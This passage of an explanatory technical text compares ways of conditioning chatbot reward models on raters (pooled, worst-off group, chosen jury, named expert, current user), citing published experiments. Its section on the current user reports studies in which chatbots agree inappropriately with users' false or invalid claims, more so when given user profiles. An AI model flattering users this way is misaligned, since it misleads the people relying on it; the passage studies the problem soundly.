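| Rater 5 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Counsellor | 20 | 1 | −2 |

The winner depends on how the developer sets the input:

| Whose judgement | Faith reply | Stages reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component alone (data-weighted) | 2.31 | 1.00 | Faith |
| Named expert: the counsellor | 1 | −2 | Faith |
| Current user: rater 17 | 3 | 1 | Faith |
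| Current user: rater 42 | −1 | 2 | Stages |
| Average over raters | 0.75 | 1.00 | Stages |
| Worst-off rater | −1 | −2 | Faith |
| Panel: 17, 42 and the counsellor | 1.00 | 0.33 | Faith |
| Panel: 42, 5 and the counsellor | 0.00 | 1.00 | Stages |

The faith reply wins the first row because rater 17 supplied most of the data. If the shared component were an equal-weight average, that row would match the average over raters and the stages reply would win. The counsellor's objection to the false claim decides the outcome only in the rows for the counsellor, the worst-off rater and the first panel.

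In a low-rank model, a developer can get the average reward by averaging the raters' vectors and scoring each reply once, because the reward is linear in the vector. This shortcut can fail in a network that takes the vector as input, since the average may not resemble any rater's vector in the training data.

### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took the worst-off option from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. They first sort raters into groups by hard clustering and fit a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$. The chatbot's policy $\pi$ then maximises

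$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a reinforcement learning step to raise it.

The objective averages over responses before it takes the minimum, so the best policy may be a mixture of responses. If we ignore the penalty and treat each rater above as a group, the best policy sends the faith reply two-thirds of the time and the stages reply one-third. Rater 42 and the counsellor then both average 0, while always sending the faith reply would leave rater 42 at −1. The mixture is better for the worst-off rater, but a third of users still read the false claim.

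The result also depends on the zero point of each rater's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. Adding 2 to both of the counsellor's rewards changes no predicted choice, but the stages reply's lowest reward would then be 0 instead of −2, and it would win the worst-off row. The average over raters avoids this problem because a constant added to one rater's rewards raises both replies' averages equally. A developer could instead measure how far each reply falls short of each rater's favourite. The two replies then tie, since each leaves somebody 3 units short. Even this measure assumes that one unit means the same thing for every rater.

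Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF by having GPT-2 continue film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and pairs of opposed preferences from P-SOUPS, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%. Chatbots trained on the 10:1 rewards beat the original model only 45–46% of the time by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF won 54.5–60% of the time by every group's standards.

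That comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, because the method learned from evenly split groups. Pooled training on an even split came within 0.8 to 8 points of it, and a test on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that pooling can fail a small group, but weak evidence that the max-min objective works better than balancing the data.

By 2025 MaxMin-RLHF had become the usual starting point for work on fairness between groups of raters. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) pointed out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward only on that group's comparisons, so it estimates a small group's reward badly and then trains the chatbot on that estimate. Their method uses a low-rank reward with one set of weights per group instead of per rater, so a small group benefits from features learned on everyone's comparisons. It restricts the weights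 as LoRe does, and assumes that the developer already knows which group each rater belongs to.

The tests used synthetic groups that both liked brevity in film reviews and correct answers to school maths problems. The table shows how well each chatbot served the minority. A chatbot trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
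|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, when the minority's share was 15% or more, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better, perhaps because the group then had enough data to train its own reward. Mukherjee and colleagues say this came at the majority's expense. That is true at 20%, but at 15% the majority also scored slightly higher with MaxMin-RLHF.

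On a third task, helpful and harmless dialogue, the majority was the worse-off group. SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score but lowered the majority's, from −0.119 to −0.329 when the minority share was 1%. It therefore did worse by the max-min standard than the method it was meant to improve.

### A chosen panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose a panel explicitly. Their system classifies online comments as toxic or not, but the same procedure could score chatbot responses:

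1. A network learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment, from the text, the annotator's ID and characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. The developer allocates seats on a jury, usually twelve, by specifying the characteristics of the person in each seat.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
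4. It returns the median of those averages, and reports how often the juries disagreed about the verdict.

The seats go to individuals, so the system does not assume that all women or all conservatives think alike. A developer can also vary the seats by topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's issues. Another feature finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. In the grief example, replacing rater 17 with rater 5 would reverse it.

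The data contained 107,620 comments with five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 4. On comments absent from training, the average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a version without annotator IDs and 0.90 for a model that gave everyone the same prediction. For 550 groups of ten annotators, the error between predicted and actual average ratings was lower, at 0.27.

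Averaging reduces errors that differ from juror to juror. If the ten errors had been independent, the average error would have fallen to roughly 0.19. Many jurors therefore probably shared some errors, which a larger panel would not remove.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition affects the results in practice, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

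Unlike toxicity ratings, rewards learned from comparisons have no common scale, so a juror with larger reward differences would have more influence on a panel's average. Counting each juror's predicted choice as one vote avoids this but ignores how strongly jurors feel.

### A named expert

When the input is set to the counsellor's tag, the model predicts what the counsellor would choose. This extends the counsellor's expert judgement to every response, but it also reproduces any mistakes the counsellor tends to make.

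The prediction has errors of its own. Suppose the counsellor picks the more accurate reply 95% of the time, and the model predicts the counsellor's choices correctly 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model picks the more accurate reply

$$0.95\times0.70+0.05\times0.30=68\%$$

of the time. A perfect expert would raise this only to 70%, so better prediction would help far more than a better expert.

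Predictions are weakest on prompts unlike any the expert has rated. Gordon and colleagues' network predicts a person's rating of a new comment from that person's ratings of similar comments. If the counsellor has rejected several replies about the five stages, a reward model can learn to mark such replies down, but it doesn't learn the rest of what the counsellor knows. The tag adds little if a new reply claims that people who don't cry are suppressing their grief and the counsellor never rated anything similar. On a Python question, the model has to extrapolate from the counsellor's taste in replies about grief, and the counsellor may know nothing about Python.

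No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether setting an expert's tag makes a reward model more factually accurate. Gordon and colleagues measured agreement with annotators' own ratings. Geva and colleagues got gains from worker IDs, but the "correct" answers came from the same workers, so those gains don't show that an ID leads to truer answers.

A direct test would use pairs of responses that differ in one checkable claim. Researchers could score each pair with the expert's tag, a random rater's tag and the average over raters, and compare the results with those of a pooled model. They should report results separately for claims like those the expert had rated, new claims in the expert's field and claims outside that field. If the expert's tag helps only with the first group, the model has memorised some corrections, and a fact-checker would be more useful.

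### The current user

Most personalisation methods set the rater input to the person asking. This is a sensible default for matters of taste, since rater 42 gains nothing from a prayer that suits rater 17. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that it helps. On all nine datasets, a personalised ranking model choosing from 64 candidate texts picked ones closer to a reference text than four general reward models did. Its lead over the best general model was between 0.010 and 0.048 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1. These gains are small, and matching wording is weak evidence of accuracy.

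The same setting rewards a chatbot for agreeing with the user's mistakes. Rater 5 gives the stages reply a reward of 3, partly because rater 5 believes in the stages. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026) separates accepting a user's false statement from always taking the user's side in moral disputes. The distinction is useful because a developer can check the user's statement against evidence, but must judge when the user deserves support in a dispute.

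Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied how much of this pressure comes from human choices. They counted how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, which is evidence against the idea that raters just like agreement. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

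The preference for agreement was stronger when users seemed less open to contradiction. A pooled reward averages this preference over all users, but a rater-conditioned reward model could learn it for each person, and would then probably reward flattery most for the users who most need correcting.

A modest bias in the reward can grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model to score well under each rule or its opposite. After 10 steps, the models rewarded for a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than those rewarded for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers chose values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values moved behaviour in both directions.

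They also tested how knowing about the user affects a chatbot, by giving 14 language models a short profile of a synthetic user, followed by a message inviting agreement with a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The smallest increase was 0.3 points, in Claude 4.6 Opus, and the largest was 21.4, in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user.

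In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to measure how often chatbots giving advice on personal disputes failed to say that the person asking was at fault. Adding a memory profile of the user increased this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect has nothing to do with the user.

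Both experiments put personal information in a chatbot's prompt instead of training on a rater-conditioned reward, so they don't measure the effect of a rater tag. They show that information about a user can make a chatbot agree with that user more, without further training. Training on a reward that predicts the user's approval would push the chatbot further toward agreement.

Users may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites findings that people trust sycophantic models more and consider them less biased. If so, collecting more ratings from the same user would strengthen the bias.

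### A common floor for safety and facts

A developer can apply a user's personal tastes to some tasks and not others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest restricting, rewriting or leaving out the user's profile when the task calls for correction. A reward model could similarly switch from scoring for the current user to using the shared component for factual questions. But "I'm struggling with a loss" doesn't look like a factual question, so a switch based only on the prompt would keep scoring for the current user and fail to stop the stages reply.

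A floor on the response would catch it:

$$\text{score}(x,y,u)=\begin{cases}r(x,y,u) & \text{if } g(x,y)\ge\tau\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ scores safety and factual accuracy, and $\tau$ is the minimum acceptable score. Because $g$ does not take $u$ as input, a user's beliefs cannot lower the standard. A fixed penalty is weaker. With a 2-unit penalty for false claims, rater 5 still gets the stages reply, which has a 3-unit lead.

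With the floor, the faith reply wins for all four raters, including rater 42, who dislikes it. The developer should then generate more candidates, such as a secular reply that says grief has no fixed order. A floor works best when there are several acceptable responses to choose from based on personal taste.

With the floor, we still have to choose whose judgement to use, but now for $g$. If $g$ is trained on pooled ratings and most raters believe in the stages, the stages reply will pass, so $g$ needs evidence or expert-checked data. It should also stay separate from the personal reward, because Dong and colleagues found that further training on preference data can lower a reward model's safety scores.

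### When a better reward does not change behaviour

After choosing $u$, the developer still has to use the reward to change what the chatbot writes. Training a separate chatbot for every user takes a lot of compute, so some methods apply the reward while the chatbot writes. At each step, reward-guided decoding adds the reward model's score for each candidate word to the chatbot's own score for that word, and picks the word with the highest total.

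Rezk, Pan and colleagues (*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, 2025) tested whether more accurate reward models guide chatbots better. They measured "policy accuracy", the share of pairs in which this combined score favours the response the user preferred. On Reddit TL;DR, the rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for chatbots of three sizes. At 0.08, the more accurate of two reward models has the higher policy accuracy only 54% of the time. On PRISM, the pooled reward model was the most accurate, but the variational method had the highest policy accuracy.

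Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To test new writing, Rezk and colleagues had chatbots write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the titles the researchers had chosen. Scores on this comparison had a slightly negative correlation with reward-model accuracy, between −0.11 and −0.15. With only eight to ten methods, the standard error is nearly 0.3, so these correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

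The scores themselves are more convincing. With the largest chatbot, the best reward-guided methods scored 45.9 to 46.0 for overlap with the real titles, although their reward models differed by up to 20 points in accuracy. Prompting with a few of the researcher's earlier abstracts and titles, without a reward model, scored 48.9. The pooled reward model rated titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, which shows why a reward model should not grade the writing it guided.

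Part of the problem may be that these reward models learned from complete responses, while guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. The results in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* fit this explanation. On seven of its nine datasets, guided decoding did better than a single unguided response but worse than picking the best of four finished ones. Picking from finished responses makes better use of the reward, but Rezk and colleagues consider it too slow for personalised chatbots. For developers choosing a reward model to do the picking, Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of a model's picks better than accuracy on earlier personalised benchmarks does.

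A developer who sets the input to the counsellor should therefore show the counsellor what the chatbot then writes, including on topics the counsellor has never rated, even if the reward model predicts the counsellor's past choices well.
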